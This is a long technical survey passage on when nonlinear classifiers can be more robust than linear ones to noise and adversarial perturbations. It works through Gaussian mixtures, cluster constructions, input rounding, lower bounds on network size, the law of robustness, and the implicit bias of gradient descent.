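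The noise level s means little without a distance to compare it with, and for a linear classifier the natural measure is s/m. Noise flips the prediction for an input at distance m from the boundary about 0.1 percent of the time at s = m/3, 2.3 percent at s = m/2, and 16 percent at s = m. A network's margin is usually unknown, so a tester can express s as a fraction of the linear model's margin, or of half the gap between the classes, and use the same values of s for both models. Testing a range of noise levels avoids relying on one at which both models are nearly perfect or both are near chance.

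Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds, because one network may be unusually good or bad. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that the spread between runs was largest at intermediate noise levels, where two models are most likely to differ. Each input also needs enough noise draws, since a hundred draws will usually miss a flip with a probability of 1 in 1,000. More draws make the estimate for one trained network more precise, but they don't show how much another run would differ.

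Finally, a comparison has to distinguish noise at test time from noise in training. On MNIST, Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that accuracy at a given level of test noise was highest when the training noise was about the same. A network trained on noisy images will therefore tend to beat a linear model trained on clean ones for a reason unrelated to depth. To isolate the effect of depth, a tester can train both models on clean data and then both on the same noisy data, and report the two comparisons separately. Small differences in how the test images are prepared can also affect accuracy. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network was 57 percent accurate on images with severe noise, but only 10 percent accurate when the noisy images had first been saved as compressed JPEG files.

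## When a nonlinear boundary can be more robust than any linear one

Whether a network can be more robust than the best hyperplane depends on how the classes are arranged. On some tasks no boundary is more robust than the best hyperplane, while on others the best hyperplane is many times closer to the data than the best nonlinear boundary.

### Two Gaussian classes leave nothing to gain

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yμ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The two classes are round clouds of equal size centred on μ and −μ. The most accurate classifier picks the nearer centre. Since ‖x + μ‖² − ‖x − μ‖² = 4x·μ, this rule is sign(x·μ), and its boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the centres. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives the same rule, with an added constant if one class is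 more common than the other. The error rate is Φ(−‖μ‖/σ), which is about 3 in 10 million when ‖μ‖ = 5σ.

Spherical noise added at test time only widens the clouds and leaves their centres in place, so sign(x·μ) remains the best rule at every noise level.

sign(x·μ) is also the best rule, linear or nonlinear, under an l2 attack of length up to ε, for any ε below ‖μ‖. An attacker can ignore the classifier and move every input by ε towards the other class's centre. This produces two clouds of the same shape with centres ‖μ‖ − ε from the origin, and every classifier has an error of at least Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)/σ) on them. The rule sign(x·μ) has exactly this error under the worst attack, because it fails only on inputs that start within ε of the hyperplane or on the wrong side of it.

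The result extends to clouds that are wider in some directions than in others. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves that the most robust classifier is still linear, and *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) adapts the proof to l-infinity attacks on classes of unequal frequency. The best weights do change with the size of the attack, however. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a formula for l2 attacks. If the features vary independently, the weight on feature i is

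μᵢ / (σᵢ² + τ),

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack's length.

For example, let one feature have mean 0.5y and standard deviation 0.1, and another have mean 2y and standard deviation 1. Without an attack, the best linear rule has weights 50 and 2 and is almost never wrong. An attack of length 1.12 makes it wrong almost every time. The best weights against that attack, for which τ = 1, are about 0.5 and 1. They give an error of 16 percent under attack and 1.2 percent without one. A network that used these weights instead of the first ones would look far more robust, but the whole gain would come from better linear weights.

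Depth can help to compute such weights. Kumano's transformer takes a list of labelled examples and a new input, and labels the new input without changing its own parameters. For a fixed list of examples, its output is a linear function of the new input. Kumano proves that, with enough layers, the transformer can approach the best robust rule as the list grows. One layer is enough for round clouds, but more are needed when the spread takes several different values. The extra layers improve the position of the boundary, which stays flat.

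The amount of training data can also matter more than the shape of the boundary. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study round clouds with ‖μ‖ = √d and a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). A linear rule with weights yx, built from a single example x with label y, is 99 percent accurate on new inputs. To reach 99 percent under l-infinity attacks of a fixed small size ε, a linear rule needs the average of about ε²√d examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method, linear or not, does better than roughly 50 percent under these attacks.

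### One hundred clusters

A nonlinear boundary can be more robust than any linear one when each class consists of several separate clusters. Suppose there are k = 100 cluster centres in d = 10,000 dimensions, all perpendicular to one another and of length √d = 100. Fifty belong to the positive class and fifty to the negative. For now, the centres are the only inputs.

The margin of any separating hyperplane is at most half the distance between the two class averages. If every positive centre is at least m from the hyperplane on one side, so is their average, and the same holds for the negative centres on the other side, so the two averages are at least 2m apart. Each average is taken over fifty perpendicular vectors of length 100, so its length is 100/√50, or about 14.1. The two averages are perpendicular to each other, so they are (100/√50) × √2 = 20 apart, and m is at most 10.

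A simple rule attains this limit. Let uⱼ be the unit vector towards centre j, and yⱼ its label. The rule sums yⱼ(uⱼ·x) over all 100 centres and takes the sign of the total. The total is ±100 at each centre, and the weight vector has length √100 = 10, so each centre is 100/10 = 10 from the hyperplane. In general, the best linear margin is √(d/k).

Any two centres are 100√2 ≈ 141.4 apart, so no classifier can have a robustness radius above 70.7 at every centre. The nearest-centre rule, which gives an input the label of the closest centre, reaches this limit. Its boundary consists of flat pieces, each halfway between two centres of opposite classes, and is about seven times as far from the centres as the best hyperplane is.

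Under random noise with a standard deviation of 10 in each coordinate, the linear rule errs on Φ(−10/10), or about 16 percent, of inputs. The nearest-centre rule errs only if the noise moves the input more than 70.7 towards one of the fifty centres of the other class. The probability of this is Φ(−7.07) for each centre, which is less than one in a trillion, so the total error rate is at most about 4 in 100 billion.

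The size of the gain depends on the number of clusters:

| Clusters, k | Best linear margin | Largest possible radius | Error of the linear rule at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 70.7 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 10 | 70.7 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 70.7 | 38% |

When each class is a single cluster, no boundary is more robust than the best hyperplane. With more clusters, a linear classifier has to use one weight vector for all of them, so its margin shrinks even though the clusters are as far apart as before.

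### A robust network for the clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, construct a ReLU network with one hidden layer that has most of the nearest-centre rule's robustness. It has one unit per cluster, with weights 4μⱼ/d and bias −2, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j. The output is the sum over all clusters of

yⱼ × max(0, 4μⱼ·x/d − 2).

At the first centre, μ₁·x/d is 1, so the first unit receives 4 − 2 = 2 and outputs 2. The other 99 units receive 0 − 2 = −2 and output zero. The network therefore outputs 2y₁, which has the correct sign.

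The most efficient attack on the linear rule takes a small step along every cluster direction at once. Suppose an attacker starts at the first centre and moves the input by 1 along each of the 100 directions uⱼ, always in the harmful sense. The total length of the move is only √100 = 10, but it lowers the linear rule's total from 100 to 0. In the network, the same move lowers the first unit's value from 2 to 1.96. It also raises the input of some other units from −2 to −1.96, but this is still below zero, so they still output zero. Steps in 99 of the 100 directions therefore don't change the network's output, because a unit that is off has no effect until a change is large enough to switch it on.

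Each unit's input changes by at most 4/√d = 0.04 per unit of distance, so an attacker starting at a centre needs a change of length 50 to bring the output to zero. To give the output the wrong sign, the attacker must also switch on a unit of the other class, and the shortest change that does both has length 70.7. Under noise with a standard deviation of 10 per coordinate, the active unit's input has a standard deviation of 0.4 around its usual value of 2. The input falls below zero, and the network gives a wrong answer or none, about 3 times in 10 million, compared with an error rate of 16 percent for the linear rule.

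The theorem also holds when the inputs of each cluster scatter around its centre, with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate, and when the centres are slightly correlated, as long as there aren't too many clusters for the dimension. Frei and colleagues prove that for large enough d, the network labels nearly every input correctly and that flipping its answer takes a change longer than √d/8. For the linear rule, a change of order √(d/k) is enough. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the guaranteed radius of 12.5 is barely above the linear margin of 10, but the guarantee is conservative, since the network's actual radius at the centres is at least 50. The advantage grows without limit as k increases. Both rules are almost perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, so the task is linearly separable apart from very rare inputs, and yet a nonlinear rule is provably more robust on it. The theorem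 shows only that such a network exists, and ordinary training on this data converges to a much less robust one.

### Rounding black-and-white inputs

A nonlinear boundary can gain robustness even more simply when each input coordinate takes only two values. In what Schmidt and colleagues call the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of x is +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, independently of the others. The model is meant to resemble MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

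Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, so that each coordinate is right 60 percent of the time. The natural linear rule counts each match with the positive pattern as +1 and each mismatch as −1. For a positive input, the total is about 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 98, so the rule is almost never wrong. An l-infinity attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.2 against the correct class lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000, which leaves an average of about zero. Other weights don't help much. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has a small error under attacks larger than 3τ, which is 0.3 here.

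One nonlinear step restores the robustness. If the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, then an attack of any size below 1 has no effect at all, because every coordinate rounds back to its original value. The linear rule applied afterwards has the same accuracy under attack as on clean inputs. Two ReLU units per coordinate can do the rounding. The function

(max(0, z + a) − max(0, z − a)) / a − 1

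equals −1 when z is below −a and +1 when z is above a, so it cancels every change of up to 1 − a.

Rounding also reduces the number of training examples needed. One labelled example is enough to learn a rounded rule with at most 1 percent error under any attack smaller than 1, provided τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). A linear learner needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to resist even attacks about as large as τ.

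How much rounding helps depends on the norm. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, a typical input is 2,000/100 = 20 from the linear rule's boundary in the l2 norm. To defeat the rounded rule, an attacker must flip about 1,000 coordinates by changing each by 1, for a total l2 change of √1,000, or about 31.6. Rounding makes the classifier five times as robust to l-infinity attacks but only 1.6 times as robust to l2 attacks.

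Schmidt and colleagues also tested the idea on real images in 2018. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed ReLU thresholds. Without adversarial training, the network came close to the best robustness then known against attacks of 0.1 per pixel. With adversarial training, it needed far fewer images to become robust. The thresholds made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. The original MNIST network could have learned these thresholds, so its lower robustness came from training, not a lack of capacity. The experiments didn't include a linear model.

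### Tasks where noise tests miss the weakness

Nakkiran uses nearly the same data to show how misleading random noise can be. Each coordinate equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. Each coordinate then has mean 0.02y, so the sign of the sum predicts y almost perfectly when there are enough coordinates. With n = 100,000 coordinates, the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of y and has a standard deviation of 316.

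Random changes of up to 0.5 in every coordinate raise that standard deviation only to 329, so the error stays below one in a billion. But an attacker can defeat the rule by moving every coordinate by just 0.02, a twenty-fifth of that maximum, which reduces the expected sum to zero. Rounding the coordinates first protects against both kinds of change. A test with random noise would not distinguish the rule with rounding from the rule without it, whereas in the cluster example random noise is enough to distinguish the linear rule from the nonlinear one.

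A linear rule can gain some protection here by using fewer coordinates, but it loses accuracy. A rule that reads a single coordinate keeps its answer under every attack smaller than 1 but is right only 51 percent of the time. Nakkiran proves that a tradeoff of this kind holds for every rule that adds up a subset of the coordinates. Rounding avoids the tradeoff here, whereas every classifier faces a similar one in the example by Tsipras and colleagues.

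On some tasks, a robust classifier must do more than clean the input, for example by rounding it, and then apply a simple rule. In one such task, the input is a string z of n bits plus one extra coordinate equal to h × g(z), where h is a small number and g is a function that outputs 0 or 1. The label is g(z). A linear rule is perfectly accurate if it checks whether the extra coordinate is above h/2. But an attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of size h, and a classifier must then compute g(z) from the bits. Nakkiran chooses a g so hard to compute that any algorithm running in less than exponential time does barely better than guessing. A more elaborate version spreads the information about g(z) over many coordinates, so that the simple rule also withstands random noise.

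A small version has four inputs. Let z have two bits, let g(z) be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and let h = 0.1. Each input consists of the clue, h·g(z), followed by the two bits. The negative inputs are (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the positive ones are (0.1, 0, 1) and (0.1, 1, 0). The class averages, (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), are only 0.1 apart, so no hyperplane can separate the classes with an l2 margin above 0.05. Inputs with different labels are at least 1.005 apart, so a nonlinear rule that uses the bits can have a margin of about 0.5. A small network can compute this g, but the hard functions in Nakkiran's theorem need an impractically large amount of computation. The number of parameters a robust network needs therefore depends heavily on the task.

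### Removing small signals

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study inputs that are weighted sums of about k of d perpendicular unit vectors M₁, ..., M_d, with k much smaller than d. The nonzero weights have sizes between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of a fixed linear combination of the weights, in which all d directions count about equally.

Without noise, a linear rule can label these inputs perfectly by applying that combination to the strengths of the directions. The resulting sum is typically around 1, but the rule's weight vector has length of order √d, so an attack of length about 1/√d is enough to change the label. The attacker spreads the change over all d directions, most of which are absent from the input.

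The nonlinear alternative measures the strength of each direction, Mᵢ·x, and ignores any value smaller than about 1/(2√k). Genuine components pass this threshold because they are at least 1/√k. Two ReLU units per direction can do the filtering:

max(0, Mᵢ·x − b) − max(0, −Mᵢ·x − b), with b ≈ 1/(2√k).

The result is zero whenever Mᵢ·x is between −b and b. Only about k directions can now influence the output, so the attacker's combined effect on them is of order √k times the length of the attack instead of √d times. To activate an absent direction, the attacker must change x by at least about b along that direction alone. The rule is therefore robust to attacks of length up to order 1/√k. With d = 10,000 and k = 25, this is 0.2, ignoring constant factors, compared with 0.01 for the linear rule. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that no classifier can do better than order 1/√k.

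Filtering also protects against random noise. If the noise has a total length of about 1, each of the 10,000 directions receives about 0.01, a tenth of the 0.1 threshold, so the filter removes nearly all of it. The linear rule adds up all 10,000 contributions, which produces a random error of about 1 and overwhelms the signal. With this much noise in the data, no linear rule is accurate even before an attack.

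A curved boundary alone doesn't provide this protection. For a noiseless, linearly separable version of the task, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that polynomials of any fixed degree achieve no better than about 50 percent accuracy under l-infinity attacks as small as 1/k^100. A two-layer ReLU network can withstand attacks of about 1/k^1.76. Low-degree polynomials bend smoothly, so they can't stay at zero for weak signals and still respond properly to strong ones.

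Real images partly fit these assumptions. Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 and found that they could reconstruct images from the first layer's features, using on average no more than about 4 percent of them. This supports the assumption that images combine a few elements from a large stock, but not the assumption that a linear combination of those elements determines the label.

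### The condition for a gain

The argument from class averages leads to a general condition. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (2019) notes that the maximum-margin hyperplane is the most robust linear classifier against l2 changes to the training points. Its margin is half the shortest distance between a weighted average of positive points and a weighted average of negative points. No classifier can have a margin larger than half the shortest distance between two points of opposite classes, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point reaches this limit. A nonlinear boundary can therefore have a larger l2 margin than any hyperplane exactly when some weighted averages of the two classes are closer together than any two points of opposite classes.

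| Task | Shortest distance between averages | Shortest distance between points | Possible gain in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 141.4 | 141.4 | none |
| One hundred clusters | 20 | 141.4 | 7 times |
| Two bits and a clue of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 10 times |

The two Gaussian classes fail the condition because the clouds overlap, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together.

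A rule built from training data has to work on new inputs as well as on a known set of points. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) reports that when classes are at least 2r apart, nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers (which compare a new input with stored examples) become accurate and robust as the training set grows. They may need a very large amount of data in high dimensions.

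The condition also gives no reason to prefer very deep networks. The cluster network, the filtering network, and the network that rounds its inputs and then adds them up each have a single hidden layer. A linear classifier would match them if its inputs were rounded or filtered beforehand. In these examples the linear model lacks only one suitable nonlinear step, and only tasks like Nakkiran's hard function require much more.

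Results on MNIST give some evidence that the condition can hold on real, nearly linearly separable data. The perturbations that defeated Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on 3s and 7s were well below half the gap that Yang and colleagues measured between different digits. However, that classifier wasn't trained to maximize its l-infinity margin, so part of its weakness may come from poor weights rather than from its linearity.

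## How large a network must be to be robust

The robust networks in the previous section were small. For example, one layer of 100 ReLU units was enough for 100 clusters. But Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that on some linearly separable tasks even the smallest robust network would be too large to build. The law of robustness, a separate result from 2021, relates a model's smoothness to its number of parameters, but it applies only when the training labels contain noise.

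### A grid of points next to a hyperplane

The proof by Li and colleagues uses inputs with d coordinates between 0 and 1. Let K be 1/(2ε), rounded down. The first d − 1 coordinates each take one of the values 1/K, 2/K, ..., 1, which gives a grid of K^(d−1) positions with one input at each. Each position has an arbitrary label, +1 or −1. The last coordinate encodes this label, with a value of 1/2 + h for +1 and 1/2 − h for −1, for some small h.

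This task is linearly separable, since sign(x_d − 1/2) is always right. Inputs with different labels also sit at different positions, so they differ by at least 1/K, and hence at least 2ε, in one of the first d − 1 coordinates. The construction of Yang and colleagues therefore gives a classifier that stays correct under every l-infinity attack smaller than ε.

Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to cε, where c is below 1. If h is no larger than cε, the attacker can erase the clue by setting the last coordinate to exactly 1/2. A robust classifier must then give the correct label for every position using only the first d − 1 coordinates. Nakkiran's task with a clue is similar, except that the difficulty there was computing a known function rather than storing an arbitrary list of labels. With ε = 0.05 and d = 61, K is 10 and the list has 10^60 entries.

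### Counting the labellings a network can produce

Li and colleagues use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension to convert the length of this list into a network size. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points, suitably placed, that the family can label in every possible way. It is d + 1 for linear classifiers in d dimensions, which agrees with Cover's count. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that it is of order WL log W for ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, as long as L is much smaller than W.

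Suppose that M parameters are enough for a robust network whatever the labels are. Different labellings may need networks of different shapes, so the proof fits all of these networks inside one large network with M units in each of M − 1 hidden layers and at most M³ parameters. With suitable weights, the large network can produce every labelling of the grid, so its VC dimension is at least K^(d−1). A network's VC dimension is at most of the order of the square of its number of parameters, which is M⁶ here. M must therefore be at least of order K^((d−1)/6), or about

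(2ε)^(−(d−1)/6).

For ε = 0.05 and d = 61, this is 10^10, up to a constant factor. The estimate is cautious, because applying the finer bound WL log W to the large network, which has about M layers, changes M⁶ to M⁴ log M and raises the required size to about 10^15.

Allowing some errors doesn't reduce the required size much. Suppose that M parameters are enough to keep the worst-case error at or below 10 percent for every labelling. Li and colleagues show that the large network can then produce at least 1.6^V different labellings on some half of the grid, which contains V points. A family with VC dimension D can produce at most (eV/D)^D labellings of V points. For D = V/10 this limit is only about 1.39^V, so D must be larger than V/10, or a twentieth of the number of points in the grid. The exponent in the bound therefore stays the same. If M is below the bound, there is at least one labelling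 on which every network of that size has a worst-case error above 10 percent when all positions are equally likely. A similar bound holds for other distributions, provided no part of the grid is much less likely than under equal probabilities.

The argument also applies to any other type of model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters, so the difficulty isn't specific to ReLU units.

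### What the theorem leaves open

Li and colleagues show that, without an attacker, an efficient algorithm can find a hyperplane with error at most β from about d/β² examples, up to a constant. But the rule sign(x_d − 1/2) is wrong on every input once the attacker can move the last coordinate by more than h, and for some labellings every network of practical size also fails on a substantial share of inputs. A fully robust network exists for any two classes 2ε apart, and order ((1 − c)ε)^(−d) parameters are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. With c = 1/2 in the example, that is about 10^98 parameters. A nonlinear boundary would be more robust than any hyperplane here, but a network of that size is impossible to build.

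The theorem can apply only to tasks on which every hyperplane has a small margin, because a hyperplane with a margin larger than the attack would already be robust with only d + 1 parameters. The grid is an extreme case of the condition in the previous section, where points of opposite classes are far apart but averages of the two classes nearly coincide.

The theorem also concerns the worst labelling. Most labellings of the grid look random, but real labels usually follow some pattern. For example, suppose that in the grid with K = 10 the label is +1 exactly when the first coordinate is above 0.55. Then sign(x1 − 0.55) has an l-infinity margin of 0.05 and withstands every attack smaller than ε. The theorem does not show whether a real task is closer to this case or to random labels.

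Real data may also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about 10 numbers can describe an MNIST digit, although it has 784 pixels. For data on a suitably smooth surface of dimension k, they prove that a robust network needs at most about (√d / ((1 − c)ε))^k̃ parameters, where k̃ is of order k log d. This bound is still nearly exponential, but in k instead of d. The guarantee covers only attacks that stay on the surface, so it doesn't apply if an attacker changes a digit's pixels in a way that no real digit could produce.

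They also prove that a network needs at least order (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2) parameters to robustly classify some pairs of classes on such a surface. These pairs don't have to be linearly separable. For d = 784, k = 10 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 2, so it sets no real limit. For ε = 0.005 it gives about 180,000, which is modest for a modern network.

### Robustness on the training points alone

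A network needs far fewer parameters if it only has to be robust around N training points. Li and colleagues prove that about Nd are enough, up to logarithmic factors, when the attack is smaller than a quarter of the gap between the classes. Their network has a small subnetwork for each positive training point. Each subnetwork outputs more than 3/4 when the input is within the attack radius of its point, and less than 1/(2N) when the input is much farther away. An input near a negative training point is far from every positive one, so the outputs sum to less than 1/2. The full network multiplies the sum by four and subtracts 5/2, which gives more than 3 − 5/2 = 1/2 near a positive point and less than 2 − 5/2 = −1/2 near a negative point.

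For 50,000 training examples from the grid task with d = 61, Nd is about 3 million. A network of roughly that size can withstand attacks on every training example, but withstanding them on new inputs may require at least about 10^10 parameters. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) makes the same comparison for tasks that a network of moderate size can learn when inputs are not attacked. Robustness on the training points takes about Nd more parameters, but robustness everywhere can require exponentially many. The paper suggests that adversarial training may therefore produce a network that is accurate on new inputs but robust only on the training set. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network fits this description, though its poor robustness on new images could have other causes.

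Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the number of parameters depends on ρ, the attack size divided by half the gap between the classes. When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), order √N parameters are enough, ignoring logarithms, which is no more than a network needs to fit the points without any robustness. For N = 50,000 and d = 784, however, that limit is about 0.00000014. Once ρ exceeds 1/(5√d), their construction uses order Nd²ρ⁴ parameters. (Unlike Li and colleagues, they also count weights that are zero.)

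Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units in the first hidden layer. Width can be necessary even when the data are linearly separable, as when the origin is labeled −1 and the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes are labeled +1. Points of opposite classes are 1 apart, so no classifier can have a margin above 1/2. The average of the unit vectors has length 1/√d, so the best hyperplane has a margin of only 1/(2√d).

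With m units in the first layer, there are at least d − m perpendicular directions in which an input can move without affecting any unit. Some standard unit vector is therefore within √(m/d) of a point that has the same first-layer values as the origin. An attacker who moves this vector and the origin by half that distance each can give both the same first-layer values, and so the same output. The margin is therefore at most √(m/d)/2, however many layers follow, so m must be at least 4d times the square of the margin. For d = 784, a margin of 0.25 requires at least 196 first-layer units, while the best hyperplane has a margin of 0.018.

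### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant and ask how small it can be for a model that fits its training data closely. They consider n examples in d dimensions, with inputs of length about 1 and labels between −1 and 1, and a family of models with p parameters, none of them extremely large.

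The law holds under two assumptions about the data. The first is isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Normal distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions. The second is that the labels contain noise, so even the best possible prediction from the input has a mean squared error σ² above zero.

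Under these assumptions, with high probability, every model in the family whose mean squared training error is at least ε below σ² satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ order of ε√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Here ε measures how far the model overfits and has nothing to do with the size of an attack.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random signs. By isoperimetry, a single function f with Lipschitz constant L can't be near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another sizeable share unless L is large. One of the two shares must be smaller than about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

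With n = 50,000 and d = 784, the product nd is 39.2 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the square root is:

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000, one per example | 28 |
| 392,000 | 10 |
| 3.92 million | 3.2 |
| 39.2 million | 1 |

A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, therefore needs about 39 million parameters, or 784 for each training example. That many are also enough when the inputs are spread over a sphere. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each training input xᵢ and add them up, which takes n(d + 1) parameters and works for any labels. For real images, they suggest replacing the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 for MNIST would reduce the requirement to about 1 to 10 million parameters, but they call this discussion highly speculative.

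The law gives little guidance on whether to add layers or widen existing ones. For networks with D layers, the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour depth. Bubeck and Sellke show that this dependence on D almost disappears if the product of the layers' largest stretching factors isn't extremely large, a condition that common training practices encourage.

### Clean labels escape the law

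The law doesn't apply when the labels are clean and linearly separable. Suppose a hyperplane separates the classes with margin γ, and scale its weights so that ‖w‖₂ = 1. The function

f(x) = (w·x + b)/γ

is then at least 1 at every positive example and at most −1 at every negative one. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. Cutting off its values at −1 and 1, which takes two ReLU units, makes it fit every label exactly without raising that constant.

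If γ = 0.1 and d = 784, this function has 785 adjustable parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 10. Putting p = 785 and ε = 1 into the law's formula would give a minimum Lipschitz constant of about 223. The law doesn't apply here, because it covers only models whose training error is below σ². With clean labels σ² is zero, and no model can have a training error below zero. Bubeck and Sellke note that they need to assume noise because the family could otherwise contain a smooth classifier with perfect accuracy, and no lower bound on the family's size would hold.

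(A margin of 0.1 does require the classes to form separate clusters. If the inputs came from a single isoperimetric distribution split evenly between the classes, γ couldn't be much above 1/√d, or 0.036.)

If a few labels are wrong, the law applies again, but only to models that fit those labels. Suppose 1 percent of the 50,000 labels in a separable task are flipped at random, so σ² is about 0.04. A function that outputs 0.98 on one side of the hyperplane and −0.98 on the other, with a smooth transition in the gap between the classes, reaches this error on average. It ignores the 500 wrong labels, and the law sets no limit on its smoothness. A network that fits all 50,000 labels must have either a large Lipschitz constant or a very large number of parameters. On such a task, the extra parameters are needed only to fit the wrong labels smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training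 once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the problem.

### Extensions of the law from 2026

Work published in 2026 relaxes several of the law's other assumptions, but none of it covers clean, linearly separable data.

The original proof assumes that the weights are bounded. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) drops this assumption for networks with one hidden layer of m piecewise-linear units, and shows that their Lipschitz constant must still be at least of order ε√(n/m), apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof uses the fact that where only one unit bends, the function's slope changes by exactly that unit's coefficient. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't change slope by more than 2L, so the coefficients that matter are bounded even if the original weights aren't. This argument doesn't extend to deeper networks, since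 Bubeck and Sellke had already found networks with one more layer and unbounded weights that violate the law.

For n = 50,000, a smooth fit needs about 50,000 hidden units, up to the logarithmic factor. Shmalo also constructs a network with twice that many units whose Lipschitz constant is below 5 when the inputs are well spread out. A linear function has no bends, and the bound on its Lipschitz constant is of order √n, or about 224. When d is several times n, a linear function can fit even random labels exactly with a constant of at most 2√n. It then separates the training set, but is far less smooth than a wide network could be. This comparison again assumes σ² > 0. With clean labels, the linear function's constant can be as low as 1/γ for any number of examples.

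*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. A log-concave density has a single hump and tails that fall at least exponentially. One example is a product of Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails than normal distributions. The rate √(nd/p) still holds if a measure of the family's complexity, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61n. For n = 50,000 that limit is about 3 million, so the figure of 39 million parameters doesn't carry over automatically. The guaranteed bound is weaker for larger families, and Peter constructs log-concave data for which some of this loss is unavoidable. This result also requires label noise above zero.

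The Lipschitz constant of a classifier's score can be a misleading measure of robustness, because multiplying the score by ten also multiplies the constant by ten without moving the boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the boundary. Let ε now be the amount by which a classifier's training error is below the lowest true error that any classifier in the family can achieve. The average distance is then at most of order (1/ε)√(p/(nd)), or of order 1/√d if that is larger. The theorem requires the lowest true error to be at least ε, so it does not apply to any network family that can represent a hyperplane separating the whole distribution, because the lowest true error is then zero.

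Smoothness on the training set doesn't by itself ensure robustness on new inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two by comparing a model's squared error under attack on new data with its error under attack on the training set. For attacks of length up to r, the difference is at least

σ² − (√T + Lr)²,

where T is the training error without attacks and L is a Lipschitz constant for the model. If a model fits all the labels in the example with 1 percent wrong, T is zero and σ² is about 0.04. With Lr = 0.1, the error under attack is then at least 0.03 higher on new data. The gap arises because the model has memorised noise that it can't predict in new examples. With clean labels σ² is zero, so the lower bound is never positive and gives no information.

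More and colleagues also derive a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant without assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had already established the same rate. For n = 50,000 examples in d = 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so in high dimensions this bound hardly grows with the amount of data.

Bubeck and Sellke expected that versions of the law might hold without noise, but that a proof would have to take the training algorithm into account. On clean, separable data, a small, smooth model can fit every label, so any need for a larger network would have to come from how training chooses among the models that fit.

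## Networks that learn a linear boundary anyway

We know from theory exactly which hyperplane a linear model learns when it is trained by gradient descent on separable data. Some networks with one hidden layer learn the same hyperplane, even when a bent boundary would be several times as robust.

### The hyperplane that gradient descent picks

Logistic regression with weights w has a loss of log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) on an example x with label y. On separable data this loss has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a separating rule lowers the loss without moving the boundary. Training therefore lengthens w without limit, and only its direction can converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the direction converges to that of the maximum-margin hyperplane from any starting weights, provided the steps are small enough.

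Once y w·x is large, each example adds about exp(−y w·x) yx to the gradient step. An example twice as far from the hyperplane as the nearest one gets the square of the nearest one's weight, which is far smaller. As w grows, the nearest examples outweigh all the others, and w becomes a weighted sum of them, which is the form the maximum-margin solution must have.

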